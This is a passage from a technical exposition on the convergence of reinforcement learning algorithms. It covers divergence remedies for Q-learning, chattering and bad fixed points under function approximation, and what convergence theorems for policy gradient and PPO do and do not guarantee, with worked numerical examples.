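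Most deep Q-learning agents use a target network, a copy of the network that supplies the targets and is refreshed only occasionally. In the two-state example with only state 1 updated, a frozen copy with weight w₀ gives a constant target of 1.8w₀. After 100 updates, w has almost reached 1.8w₀, and the agent copies it into the target network. The weight has grown 1.8-fold instead of 2,200-fold, but it will grow 1.8-fold again over the next 100 updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues also observe that a target network slows the linear example's divergence without stopping it. In their Atari runs, the methods with target networks were the most stable. Double Q-learning, which also uses one network to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it, diverged softly in only about 10% of runs.

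A target network with long freezing periods applies ΠT repeatedly, so on its own it converges only where repeated application of ΠT does. A guarantee for Q-learning requires more, and Chen and Maguluri describe a version for linear approximators that also truncates the estimates to the range of possible values. It is provably stable and reaches an accuracy of ε, up to an approximation error, with a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε².

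That last error can be large. In the task from the start of this section, both states lead to state 2 and γ = 0.99. If the rewards are known only to lie between −1 and 1, the agent can clip its value estimates at 100. From a small positive w, the estimates grow until the estimate for state 2 reaches this limit. Both targets are then 99, and w settles at the best fit, 59.4. The algorithm has converged to 59.4 for state 1 and a clipped 100 for state 2, although both true values are zero.

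Experience replay stores the agent's past steps and trains on random samples of them. This makes successive updates less alike and keeps older states in the training data. If state 2 ends the episode, uniform replay of whole episodes samples both states equally often, which prevents divergence in the two-state example. But the stored data comes from many past policies, which makes learning more off-policy, and it includes nothing about state-action pairs the agent never tried. Replay makes the samples closer to independent, as many proofs assume, but it doesn't satisfy the proofs' other conditions.

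Gradient temporal-difference (TD) methods change the update. Ordinary TD learning treats the target as constant, although changing w also changes the target. In the two-state example, the error is 0.8w and half its square is 0.32w². The full derivative of that is 0.64w, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 multiplies w by 0.936, whereas the ordinary TD update multiplies it by 1.08. With random transitions, an unbiased estimate of the full derivative would need two independent next states from the same starting state. Gradient methods such as TDC (TD learning with gradient correction) avoid this by learning a second set of weights that estimates the average error. They use these weights to reduce a fixed measure of error, the distance between the value estimates and the result of applying ΠT to them. The standard guarantees assume a fixed policy to evaluate, a fixed data distribution, linear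 features and suitable step sizes.

These methods stop the divergence on Baird's example, but Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that they converge very slowly there. A newer variant, Impression GTD, reduced the error by a roughly constant factor per step in Yao's experiments. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) found that TDC's performance on the same example depends critically on the step size, and that an implicit form of the update makes it much less sensitive. Emphatic TD learning instead reweights updates to compensate for off-policy data. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the original emphatic TD algorithm converges on a two-state example but diverges on Baird's. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such remedies had mostly not been extended to nonlinear approximators and had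 seen little practical use.

Regularization adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. With a penalty of strength η, the factor in the two-state example becomes 1 + 0.1(0.8 − η), so w shrinks once η exceeds 0.8. When a linear approximator is used to evaluate a fixed policy, a strong enough penalty guarantees convergence if the step sizes are small enough. But the penalty also biases the result. With η = 1, a weight whose target is always 10 settles at 5. This bias doesn't appear in the two-state example because the correct weight there is zero.

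### Theorems for neural networks

Achiam and colleagues wrote in 2019 that standard deep Q-learning had no known convergence guarantee, but that some results existed for the closely related Neural Fitted Q Iteration. In each round, that method computes targets from the current network, then fits the network to them.

Separate rounds are easier to analyse because a limit on the error of each fit also limits the long-run error. Suppose each fit comes within ε of TQ for every state and action. If the error before a round is e, the error afterwards is at most γe + ε, so the long-run error is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the estimates end up within 10 of the correct values. The triad cannot make the estimates diverge here because the assumption rules out projections that land far from their targets. The two-state task violates this assumption, since even the best fit misses the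 target for state 1 by 0.792w, an error that grows with the estimates. Nobody can check the assumption for a large network, because it covers every state, including those the agent has never visited.

Theorists can also study extremely wide networks, in which each weight moves so little during training that K barely changes. Such a network behaves almost like a linear approximator with fixed features, so results for linear methods apply approximately, under the same conditions. However, the network hardly learns new features, which is a large part of what practitioners want from deep learning.

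Recent theory has made most of its progress on linear approximators, the setting of both *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) and *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026). *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives one of the more explicit results, for robust Q-learning, which prepares for the worst case within a set of possible transition probabilities. Its theorem bounds the largest error over all states and actions for every discount factor below 1, using data from a single trajectory. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, fixed linear features, a data-collecting policy that keeps trying every action in every state, and an explicit projection that keeps the weights within bounds. The amount of data sufficient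 for a target error ε grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving the error can take 64 times as much data. The method also ran with neural networks on a simulated pendulum, but the theorem does not cover that experiment, and the paper lists learned features and replay as open problems.

In a general survey from 2026, Chen and Maguluri write that the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation is still not fully understood, and that even the linear version can be unstable. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that there are no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings. That is slightly too broad, since on-policy linear evaluation has had such a guarantee since 1997, but it fairly describes training a deep Q-network to find a good policy.

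Liu, Xie and Zhang's boundedness result for linear Q-learning is consistent with Baird's counterexample because their agent explores according to its current value estimates, while Baird's data come from a fixed policy that does not depend on the estimates.

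## Why bounded estimates can still fail to settle

When an agent acts greedily on approximate values, its estimates determine its policy, the policy determines which states it visits, and training fits the estimates to those states. Suppose two actions have almost equal estimates. The agent takes the one with the higher estimate, the resulting data lower that estimate, and the other action becomes the greedy choice. If the data from that action reverse the order again, the policy can keep switching forever without any estimate growing large, which is called chattering. In a table, each entry has a correct value to settle at, but when estimates share weights, there may be no weights at which both the estimates and the policy stop changing.

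### Gordon's example

Geoffrey Gordon described the standard example in a 1996 technical report. It uses SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning, except that its target uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is exploratory, instead of the highest value. SARSA therefore learns on-policy, which removes one part of the deadly triad. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023) reran the example with Gordon's settings in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*.

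Each episode has two steps. In the start state the agent chooses an upper or a lower path, and neither choice earns a reward. The upper path leads to a state whose only action gives −2, and the lower path to one whose only action gives −1. The approximator has one weight, u, for choosing the upper path and another, l, for choosing the lower. The two states that follow share a third weight, m. There is no discounting, and the step size is 0.01. With ε set to 0.1, an ε-greedy agent takes the greedy path in 95% of episodes.

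After each episode, SARSA moves m a hundredth of the way towards the reward, and moves the estimate for the chosen path a hundredth of the way towards m. Both u and l therefore move towards the same number, although one path is clearly better. The level of m depends on the policy. It settles around −1.05 if the lower path is greedy, and would settle around −1.95 if the upper path stayed greedy. The average updates lead to the following cycle:

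1. While the lower path is greedy, l soon reaches m, at about −1.05. The agent updates u in only 5% of episodes, so the gap between u and m closes by about 0.05% per episode. This takes thousands of episodes.
2. When the gap is no larger than the random fluctuations in l, a few episodes with a reward of −2 push l below u. The upper path becomes greedy and m falls.
3. Now m is below both estimates. The greedy path gets most of the updates, so its estimate falls faster and drops below the other. The greedy path switches every few episodes, the agent takes both about equally often, and all three weights fall towards −1.5.
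4. Once u and l have caught up with m, a fluctuation lifts m above them while the lower path is greedy. Now l rises faster than u, so the lower path stays greedy and the cycle starts again.

On a progress chart, this agent's reward would stay at about −1.05 per episode for thousands of episodes, drop towards −1.5 for several hundred, and then recover. The flat stretch would look the same as a run that had settled.

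Zhang and colleagues replaced the ε-greedy policy with a softmax policy that still takes a random action 10% of the time. A parameter called the temperature controls how sharply this policy favours the higher estimate. At a temperature of 0.01, which is nearly greedy, the estimate for the upper path kept oscillating. The oscillation stopped when they cut all rewards to a tenth, which has the same effect on this policy as raising the temperature tenfold. With rewards four times as large, the estimates chattered but did not diverge. Zhang and colleagues plotted single runs because the peaks of some runs can cancel the valleys of others, making the average look settled while every run is still oscillating.

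The weights can't diverge in this example, as Gordon later proved for a version of SARSA that keeps its policy fixed within each episode. Whether they settle is less clear. Zhang and colleagues write, following Gordon's report, that a shrinking step size slows the chattering but never ends it. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, conjecture instead that with suitably shrinking steps all three weights converge to a common value, which differs from run to run, and that only the greedy policy may keep switching. The cycle above suggests that the answer depends on how quickly the step size shrinks. Chattering can continue if the gap between u and l closes faster than the noise fades, but it may stop if the steps shrink quickly.

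### Greedy regions and sliding

In 1999, Sutton listed the behaviour of SARSA among the open theoretical questions of reinforcement learning. He observed that its weights "seem to chatter in the neighborhood of a good policy" and asked how good that policy is guaranteed to be. Gopalan and Thoppe later showed that it can be bad.

They divide the space of possible weights into greedy regions. All weights in one region produce the same greedy policy. For a linear approximator, the average update within a region is a linear function of the weights, and under a stability condition it moves them towards a single point, which they call the region's landmark. If the landmark lies inside the region, the weights can settle there. If it lies outside, the weights cross into another region on the way, the policy changes, and the updates then move them towards the new region's landmark.

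The average update jumps at a border. Gopalan and Thoppe illustrate this with a single weight whose update is −1 when the weight is positive and +1 otherwise. With shrinking steps, the weight converges to 0, but the update is never zero and keeps changing sign. An ordinary differential equation, the usual tool for analysing such algorithms, has no solution that starts at 0. They therefore use a differential inclusion, which allows several directions of movement at one point. On a border, it allows every weighted average of the updates on the two sides. At 0, these averages include 0, so the weight can rest there.

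With more weights, the updates on both sides of a border may push the weights towards it. The weights then slide along the border until they reach a point where some weighted average of the two updates is zero. The weights converge at this sliding attractor, but the greedy policy can switch forever.

Gopalan and Thoppe found such an attractor in a task with two states and two actions. The approximator has two weights, and setting them to (1, 0) gives the optimal Q-values exactly. They trained a linear version of DQN on this task, with a small replay memory, a target network, 5% exploration and step sizes of 2/n. Three runs started from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was optimal. One run ended at the optimal policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one kept oscillating between two other bad policies.

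The published transition probabilities, rewards and features are enough to work out where the landmarks lie and how much each greedy policy earns without exploration:

| Action in state 1, action in state 2 | Average reward per step | Landmark | Region in which the landmark lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 (optimal) | 0.22 | (1, 0) | its own |
| 2, 2 | −0.02 | (0.23, −0.59) | its own |
| 1, 1 | −0.14 | (−0.61, −0.14) | that of 1, 2 |
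| 1, 2 | −0.26 | (−1.18, 0.69) | that of 1, 1 |

The weights can stay at either of the first two policies indefinitely. Each of the other two policies has its landmark in the other's region, so learning under either one moves the weights toward the other, and they end up on the border between the two regions. These two policies also have the lowest rewards. The unlucky runs started at the optimal policy, so more training would not have helped them.

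The theorem behind this analysis covers linear Q-learning and SARSA with ε-greedy exploration and suitably shrinking step sizes. It also assumes that each update uses a state newly drawn from the current policy's long-run distribution. Zhang and colleagues object that such samples are hard to obtain when the policy changes at every step. Q-learning needs a further stability condition, which SARSA meets automatically. The limit can depend on chance, as in the two-state task. There, Gopalan and Thoppe identify the two landmarks, the sliding point and one unstable point that noise would push the weights away from, though they don't formally prove that the list is complete.

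In another of their two-state tasks, Q-learning approaches the same weight vector from any starting weights, without chattering, but the greedy policy there is the worst of the four. It earns about −0.95 per step, while the best policy earns about 0.05. The parameters, the policy and the return all converge, so no test of whether training has settled could detect the failure.

### Missing, multiple and bad fixed points

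Chattering and convergence to a bad policy can have the same cause. Young and Sutton show this with three tasks that differ only in when the rewards arrive. In each, the agent chooses a left or a right path, then passes through two more states. The total reward is always 2 on the right path and 0 on the left. The approximator gives the first state on each path the same estimate as the last state on the other path.

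They first analyse approximate policy iteration, which repeats two steps. It fits the estimates to the true values of the states that the current policy visits, and then switches to the greedy policy for those estimates. A fixed point is a set of estimates that both steps leave unchanged. The outcomes are as follows:

| Task | Estimates after following left (left, right) | Estimates after following right (left, right) | Outcome |
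|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | switches forever |
| Multiple fixed points | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | keeps the path it starts with |
| Worst case | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | always ends on the left path |

In the worst-case task, an agent on the right path learns the correct value of every state it visits. The path gives a reward of −1 before its last state and 3 after it, so that state is worth 3 and the whole path is worth 2. The first state on the left path shares the last state's estimate of 3, so the left path looks better and the agent switches. It then learns correct values along the left path, and these make the right path look worth −1, so it never switches back.

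The evaluation step is exact on the visited states, uses only data from the current policy, and does not bootstrap. Removing off-policy training and bootstrapping, two parts of the deadly triad, therefore does not prevent these failures. They occur because the agent chooses between actions using its estimates of states it has not visited.

The oscillating task has no fixed point. Zhang and colleagues credit De Farias and Van Roy (2000) with the general result that approximate policy iteration may have no fixed point if the policy jumps as the estimates change, as an ε-greedy policy does, but has at least one if the policy changes continuously. Even then, the fixed point may not be unique or good, and the algorithm may not reach it.

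Young and Sutton also ran learning algorithms on the three tasks, 30 times each. In the first task, Q-learning oscillated, while two actor-critic methods, which learn a separate softmax policy alongside the values, settled on a mixture of both paths. In the worst-case task, all three algorithms consistently converged to the left path. Q-learning moved towards the better path at first, then returned to the left one as its estimates became more accurate. Stopping at the first sign of success would have produced a better policy than full training did.

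They found related behaviour in small neural networks trained with DQN on versions of the tasks without exact sharing. Networks with four hidden units eventually performed well on all three tasks, though very slowly on the worst-case task. Networks with two hidden units could not represent every state's value separately, and their policies oscillated on the first task. On the worst-case task, 7 of the 30 two-unit networks ended with nearly equal estimates and an oscillating policy, and the others usually converged to the inferior path. But on the task with multiple fixed points, every two-unit network eventually found the better path, although many had first approached the worse one. Young and Sutton could not tell whether this was a general property of DQN or specific to their setup.

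Schaul and colleagues found in Atari experiments that full-sized networks also change the greedy action in many states with every update. This policy churn means that small changes to the weights are enough to reverse the order of the top actions in many states. Chattering requires this sensitivity, but churn does not prove chattering, because the switching could eventually stop.

### Exploration that keeps the weights bounded

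Linear Q-learning can diverge, so for this algorithm boundedness is itself a useful result. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved it for agents that explore with a modified softmax policy. Such an agent picks a uniformly random action with probability ε. Otherwise it picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(κ Q(s, a)), where κ = κ₀ / max(1, ‖w‖).

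Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and κ₀ is a positive constant, following the form used by Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026) in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*. In an ordinary softmax policy κ is constant, so the policy becomes greedier as the weights grow and the differences between the estimates widen. Liu, Xie and Zhang describe a feedback loop in which the greedier policy exploits errors in the estimates and drives the weights up further. The modified policy avoids this loop because, once ‖w‖ exceeds 1, doubling all the weights doubles the estimates but halves κ, so the action probabilities stay the same.

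Liu and colleagues' 2025 theorem adds a rate. It shows how quickly the average of ‖w‖² falls below a constant that depends on the task, the features and the discount factor. The theorem requires that:

- the task has finitely many states and actions, and the estimates are linear in fixed features;
- a uniformly random policy can reach every state from every other, without being locked into a fixed rhythm of visits;
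- the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 0.5 and at most 1;
- ε is positive but small enough, and κ₀ and t₀ are large enough.

The agent needs no target network, replay memory, penalty or limit on the weights. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues strengthens the conclusion by showing that, for p above 2/3, the weights approach a fixed ball around zero with probability 1, at a known rate.

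The proof requires a small ε and a large κ₀, both of which make the agent explore less. Less exploration helps because Q-learning's target contains the greedy action. An agent that behaves almost greedily collects data close to what the greedy policy would produce, so learning is nearly on-policy. Meyn notes that the proof resembles the one for on-policy TD learning. The proof also requires the action probabilities to change smoothly with the weights, which excludes ε-greedy exploration.

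The theorem does not cover Baird's example, where the training policy is fixed. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives an example with a single weight in which, depending on the features, a fixed training policy leaves the Q-learning equation with no solution or makes the algorithm unstable. The modified softmax policy keeps the weight bounded in the same example.

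Liu and colleagues also ran linear Q-learning with the modified softmax policy on a version of Baird's task, and the weights stayed bounded for 1,500 steps in all ten runs. This is weak support for the theorem, because the runs used a constant step size, which the theorem doesn't cover. Also, as the paper describes the task, every action leads to state 7, so nearly all the data come from that state under any policy, instead of evenly from all seven states as in Baird's example.

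### Why a bounded set is weaker than an optimal limit

A bound on the weights of a linear approximator does not rule out any greedy policy. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number rescales every estimate but preserves their order, so the greedy policy stays the same. The ball around zero in Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore contains weights for every greedy policy the approximator can represent, including the worst, however small the ball is. Zhang and colleagues say that their result for SARSA, which also concerns a bounded region, describes the size of the weights and not the performance of the policy.

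Bounded estimates can also have more than one possible limit. Meyn's theorem guarantees that the equation Q-learning tries to solve has at least one solution under the modified softmax policy, but it left open whether there is only one and whether the weights converge to it. Mehta and Meyn showed that there can be more than one, using an example with two weights. The approximator can represent the optimal Q-values exactly, yet the equation has two solutions. Of ten runs from the same starting weights, nine went to one solution and the tenth approached the other. Gradient descent on the mean squared Bellman error (the average squared gap between estimates and targets) doesn't remove the problem, because this error has two local minima in their example.

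Some theorems guarantee that linear SARSA converges to a single point, but they require the action probabilities to change only slightly when the estimates change. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for a softmax policy with bounded weights, this can require a temperature so high that the agent acts almost at random, which limits how much it can use what it has learned.

Q-learning probably cannot be guaranteed to reach the optimum efficiently in general. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kane and others that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when the optimal Q-values are linear in the given features. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time on every such task.

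## What policy gradient methods do guarantee

A Q-learning agent improves its policy only indirectly, by improving its estimates, so even accurate estimates can lead to a bad greedy choice. Policy gradient methods skip the greedy step and repeatedly adjust the policy's weights θ in the direction that increases the expected return J(θ). A small change to the weights changes the action probabilities only slightly, so the jumps that cause chattering do not occur. In general, these methods guarantee only that the gradient of J eventually approaches zero. When the policy is stored as a table, they provably converge to an optimal policy, but this may take extremely long because the gradient can be almost zero even at a policy that is close to the worst possible.

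### The gradient of expected return

The expected return adds up, over all possible episodes τ, the probability of the episode times its return: J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) G(τ). Since ∇P = P ∇log P, its gradient is also an average over episodes:

∇J(θ) = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)].

The logarithm of an episode's probability is the sum of one term for the start state, one for each transition and one for each action. Only the action terms depend on the policy parameters θ, so the agent can estimate the gradient of expected return without knowing how the environment works. It runs some episodes and makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed.

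This estimate is unbiased but noisy. Most implementations reduce the noise by replacing the return with the advantage A(s, a), which is the Q-value of the action minus the average value of the state under the current policy. With exact advantages, the average stays the same. For the discounted return, with t counting steps from 0, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

If a softmax policy stores a separate score for every action in every state, the slope of J along one score is

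d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a),

where d(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted. The slope is therefore small if the agent rarely visits the state, rarely picks the action, or would gain little by picking it more often. Only the last of these is a sign of a good policy.

### What a vanishing gradient means

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, state the standard result that the gradient of J converges to zero with probability 1 if J is smooth and bounded above, the gradient estimates are unbiased with limited noise, and the step sizes shrink suitably. Every finite point that the weights keep returning to is then stationary, meaning that the gradient there is zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* describes this kind of result as folklore and notes that it doesn't establish whether the method finds a good policy, or how fast. A stationary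 point can be a local maximum, a saddle or a flat stretch. The weights may also grow forever, as they do when a softmax policy approaches a deterministic one.

Even this guarantee weakens with a constant step size, because noise in the gradient estimates keeps θ fluctuating around a peak, just as noise keeps the entries of a Q-learning table fluctuating. A nearly deterministic softmax policy can be an exception, since the noise in its gradient estimates shrinks along with the gradient.

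### Two actions and a flat curve

A flat reward curve can be misleading even in a task with one state and two actions. Each episode consists of one action, and the reward is 1 for the better action and 0 for the other. The policy has a single weight θ and picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the expected return is p and its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p).

Suppose that p starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.1. The first update raises θ by 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0001. This raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, or about 10⁻⁷. The agent has exact gradients and no local maximum in its way, yet its progress looks like this:

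| Expected return | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,100 |
| 0.9 | 10,300 |
| 0.99 | 11,200 |
| 0.999 | 20,300 |

For the first 9,000 updates, the curve stays within 1% of the worst possible return. The return then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in fewer than 300 updates. Anyone who stopped training during the early flat stretch would keep a policy that is close to the worst possible.

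Checking the gradient instead would not help, because p(1 − p) has the same value at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.999. Sampling makes the early stretch even harder to read. An agent that estimates the gradient from its own episodes has a 37% chance of never seeing the reward in 1,000 episodes, and until it sees one, its estimated gradient is exactly zero. (Experiments with deep networks have also measured long plateaus, which a later section covers.)

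The return can also level off at a fairly high value. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran exact gradient ascent on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. Its return would have stayed near 0.9 for much of that time, and a chart of the return would not have shown that 1 was possible.

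### Global convergence with a table

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that gradient ascent makes a tabular softmax policy optimal in the limit, from every state, if the gradients are exact, the constant step size is small enough, and the training start distribution gives every state a positive probability. Mei and colleagues bounded the rate of this convergence, showing that the optimality gap after t updates is at most a constant divided by t. They also proved a matching lower bound: for large enough t, the gap shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t unless the objective is changed.

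The constant in the upper bound contains 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the policy ever gives to the optimal action in any state during the run. This probability is always positive, but in general nobody knows it in advance. In the two-action example, c is 0.001, so 1/c² is a million. Starting from equal probabilities would avoid the problem in that example, and the agent would reach an expected return of 0.9 after about 130 updates.

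The start distribution matters because d(s) multiplies the slope at every state s, so the policy never improves in a state that training never reaches. Mei and colleagues construct a task in which leaving a state out of the start distribution makes gradient ascent converge to a policy that is suboptimal from at least one state. This is harmless if the agent will never need the omitted state, but serious if the agent could earn a large reward there and hardly ever reaches it.

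*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* illustrates the serious case with a chain of H + 2 states. Only the last state gives a reward, and only one of the four actions leads towards it. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities, and the agent picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state. With H = 1,000 and a discount factor of 1,000/1,001, the paper's bounds put the gradient's size below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy's discounted return is at least 125 below the optimum. An agent learning from sampled episodes would practically never see a reward, so its estimated gradient would be zero and its reward curve would be flat.

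If episodes started at random points along the chain, the agent would get experience near the reward. The policy it learned would also work from the usual start, since a single policy can be optimal from all states. But most environments fix where episodes begin. Cart-pole, for example, always starts near the centre with the pole almost upright, so it does not meet the theorem's condition.

For the version that adjusts action probabilities directly, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* bounds how far the best policy found during training can be from optimal. That policy need not be the last one, so choosing the checkpoint the bound covers requires measuring returns. According to the paper, the episodes collected to estimate gradients can also be used to compare the policies.

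Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-Polynomial Time and Validation Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, object that most such theorems bound only an average gap across states, weighted by how often an optimal policy visits them. That average can be small even when the gap in some state is large. For policy mirror descent, a tabular method, they prove a bound that holds in every state. The bound uses the advantage gap, a computable quantity that can also serve as a stopping test.

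### Convergence can take exponential time

Equal starting probabilities and a well-spread start distribution do not guarantee reasonable speed in larger tasks. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, gave the agent both, along with exact gradients and at most three actions per state. They built tasks with |S| states on which softmax policy gradient with step size α needs at least

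(c₁/α) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and do not depend on the task. The number of states is raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look.

The tasks contain a chain of key states. Ignoring constants, the number of updates each state takes is at least the number for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The best action in one state may lead to more reward only after the agent has learned to act well in others. Until then, gradient ascent can lower that action's probability. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games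 and Control* (2023) explains that the method becomes very slow when the probability of the optimal action is close to zero.

This is a worst case on purpose-built tasks, and the theorem applies only when the number of states is at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶. For γ = 0.97, that is about 1.4 billion times the constant. The result still shows that tabular softmax policy gradient is not guaranteed in general to converge in a practical amount of time.

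Changing the update can remove the delay. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy, this removes the factors d(s) and π(a | s), so each score changes in proportion to the advantage alone. In the two-action example, θ rises by 0.1 per update, and p passes one half after 70 updates instead of 10,100. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that this method gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 20,000 updates. The proof again assumes exact gradients, so it requires knowing the advantage of every action, including those the agent almost never tries.

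Another common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Mei and colleagues proved that it makes the gap to the optimum shrink exponentially, but this is the optimum of the objective that includes the bonus. The bonus also may not help much at the start. In the two-action example, a bonus weight of 0.1 makes the first update only 1.7 times as large as without it.

### Where practice leaves the theorems

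Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network and usually departs from the theory in four other ways. PPO (proximal policy optimization) departs from it in all four.

PPO and other actor-critic methods cannot compute exact advantages, so they train a second network, the critic, to estimate them. An inaccurate critic can bias the gradient, and the advantages it must estimate change as the policy changes.

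PPO also makes many updates on each batch of episodes before collecting a new one. The first update can follow an unbiased gradient estimate, but later updates use data collected before the policy changed.

PPO clips its objective to limit the mismatch. Suppose the clipping range is 0.2, a common choice, and an action that had a probability of 0.5 when the agent took it turned out better than average. Once updates have raised that probability to 0.6, the sample stops raising it further, though other samples still may. The clipped objective is a substitute for expected return, and its gradient generally differs from the gradient of expected return after the first update.

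The fourth departure is that most implementations omit the weight γᵗ from the gradient formula. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 400 of a cart-pole episode should get a weight of 0.018, but these implementations give it a weight of 1. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) attributes the omission to stability and lower variance. The implementations still discount future rewards when they compute advantages, so their updates don't follow the gradient of either the discounted or the undiscounted return.

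Nota and Thomas proved that this mixed update need not be the gradient of any function, and they gave an example for every discount factor below 1. When the update is not a gradient, the stationary-point theorem does not apply. Nota and Thomas also reviewed eight papers whose methods are implemented in a popular code library, including the paper that introduced PPO. All the implementations omitted the weighting, and only one paper acknowledged the omission.

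Their most extreme example uses γ = 0 and the same probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 2 more than action 2. In the second state, it earns 4 less immediately, but the rewards from there to the end sum to 98 instead of −98. Always choosing action 1 is therefore best. The correctly weighted gradient counts only the first state and raises p. Without the weighting, the two states contribute 2p(1 − p) and −4p(1 − p) to the gradient, so p falls towards zero and the total return falls towards −99, the worst possible. With these rewards, the failure happens only with a discount factor below 0.01, far from the usual 0.99, so the example shows only that there is no general guarantee. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) regard leaving out the weighting as harmless in practice, though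 they keep it in their own proofs.

### Recent theorems for PPO

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023), an early theoretical result on these departures, proves that a variant of PPO reaches an optimal policy, whether a table or neural networks represent the policy. With neural networks, the gap between the best policy found and an optimal one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations. But the variant fits its policy in two separate steps, and its networks' errors are small only if the networks are wide and train long enough in each iteration.

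Döring and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the convergence of PPO remained largely open, and that they knew of no result that allowed for reused, reshuffled data. They treat PPO as gradient ascent with increasingly biased steps, and prove that the bias is at most proportional to the distance the weights have moved since the agent collected the batch. With K exact updates per batch, their bound on the smallest squared gradient has one term proportional to 1/K and another proportional to (K − 1)(2K − 1). Going from 2 to 10 updates per batch divides the first term by 5 and multiplies the second by 57. The second term is also proportional to the square of the step size, so extra updates add little to it when the steps are small.

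Döring and colleagues' theorem for sampled data assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a policy whose log-probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and a critic whose error stays within a fixed bound everywhere. The final bound includes terms for the noise in each batch and for the critic's error, and more training does not remove either. The bound also applies only to the point in the run with the smallest expected squared gradient, and a reward curve does not show which point that is. They call the constants huge and offer the theorem as structural insight rather than practical advice.

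In October 2026, Su, Liu and colleagues, in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analysed a critic that learns alongside the policy, together with clipping and reused data. They bound both the average squared gradient and the critic's error. Besides smoothness and bounded rewards, their main theorem requires that:

- every relevant action keeps at least a fixed minimum probability under every policy;
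- the critic can represent the true values, and its training problem is well behaved near the solution;
- the critic learns from complete returns, without bootstrapping;
- the policy stays within a set distance of the one that collected the batch.

The first requirement conflicts with the usual goal of approaching a deterministic optimum, because a softmax policy that does so drives the probabilities of the other actions to zero. The bound also has a floor that more updates alone do not lower. To remove it, the batches must grow while the step sizes and the permitted distance shrink. Under the schedule that Su and colleagues propose, reducing the bound on the average squared gradient tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates and 3,200 times as many fresh episodes. They state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO. Their experiments used tasks of two and eight steps.

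The newest result, from *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (November 2026), is narrower still. The paper proves convergence to a stationary point for a PPO-style planning method that samples from bell-shaped distributions with a fixed spread. The proof assumes exact averages instead of estimates from samples.

In MathWorks' toolbox manual, *Train Reinforcement Learning Agents* warns that no reinforcement learning algorithm is guaranteed to get even close to a local optimum unless many assumptions hold. The typical assumptions it lists are access to the environment's state, finitely many states and actions, known dynamics, a tabular or linear approximator, and suitable, decaying exploration and learning rates. No single theorem needs all of them. Tabular Q-learning, for example, converges without known dynamics. But training a neural network with PPO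 on a robot's continuous joint angles, at a constant learning rate, meets almost none of them.

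## How reward per episode is measured and what distorts it

The reward per episode on a practitioner's chart has gone through several steps of processing, and each step can push it up or down, however many episodes it covers. (Averaging too few episodes adds random error, which the next section discusses.)

### From single rewards to a curve

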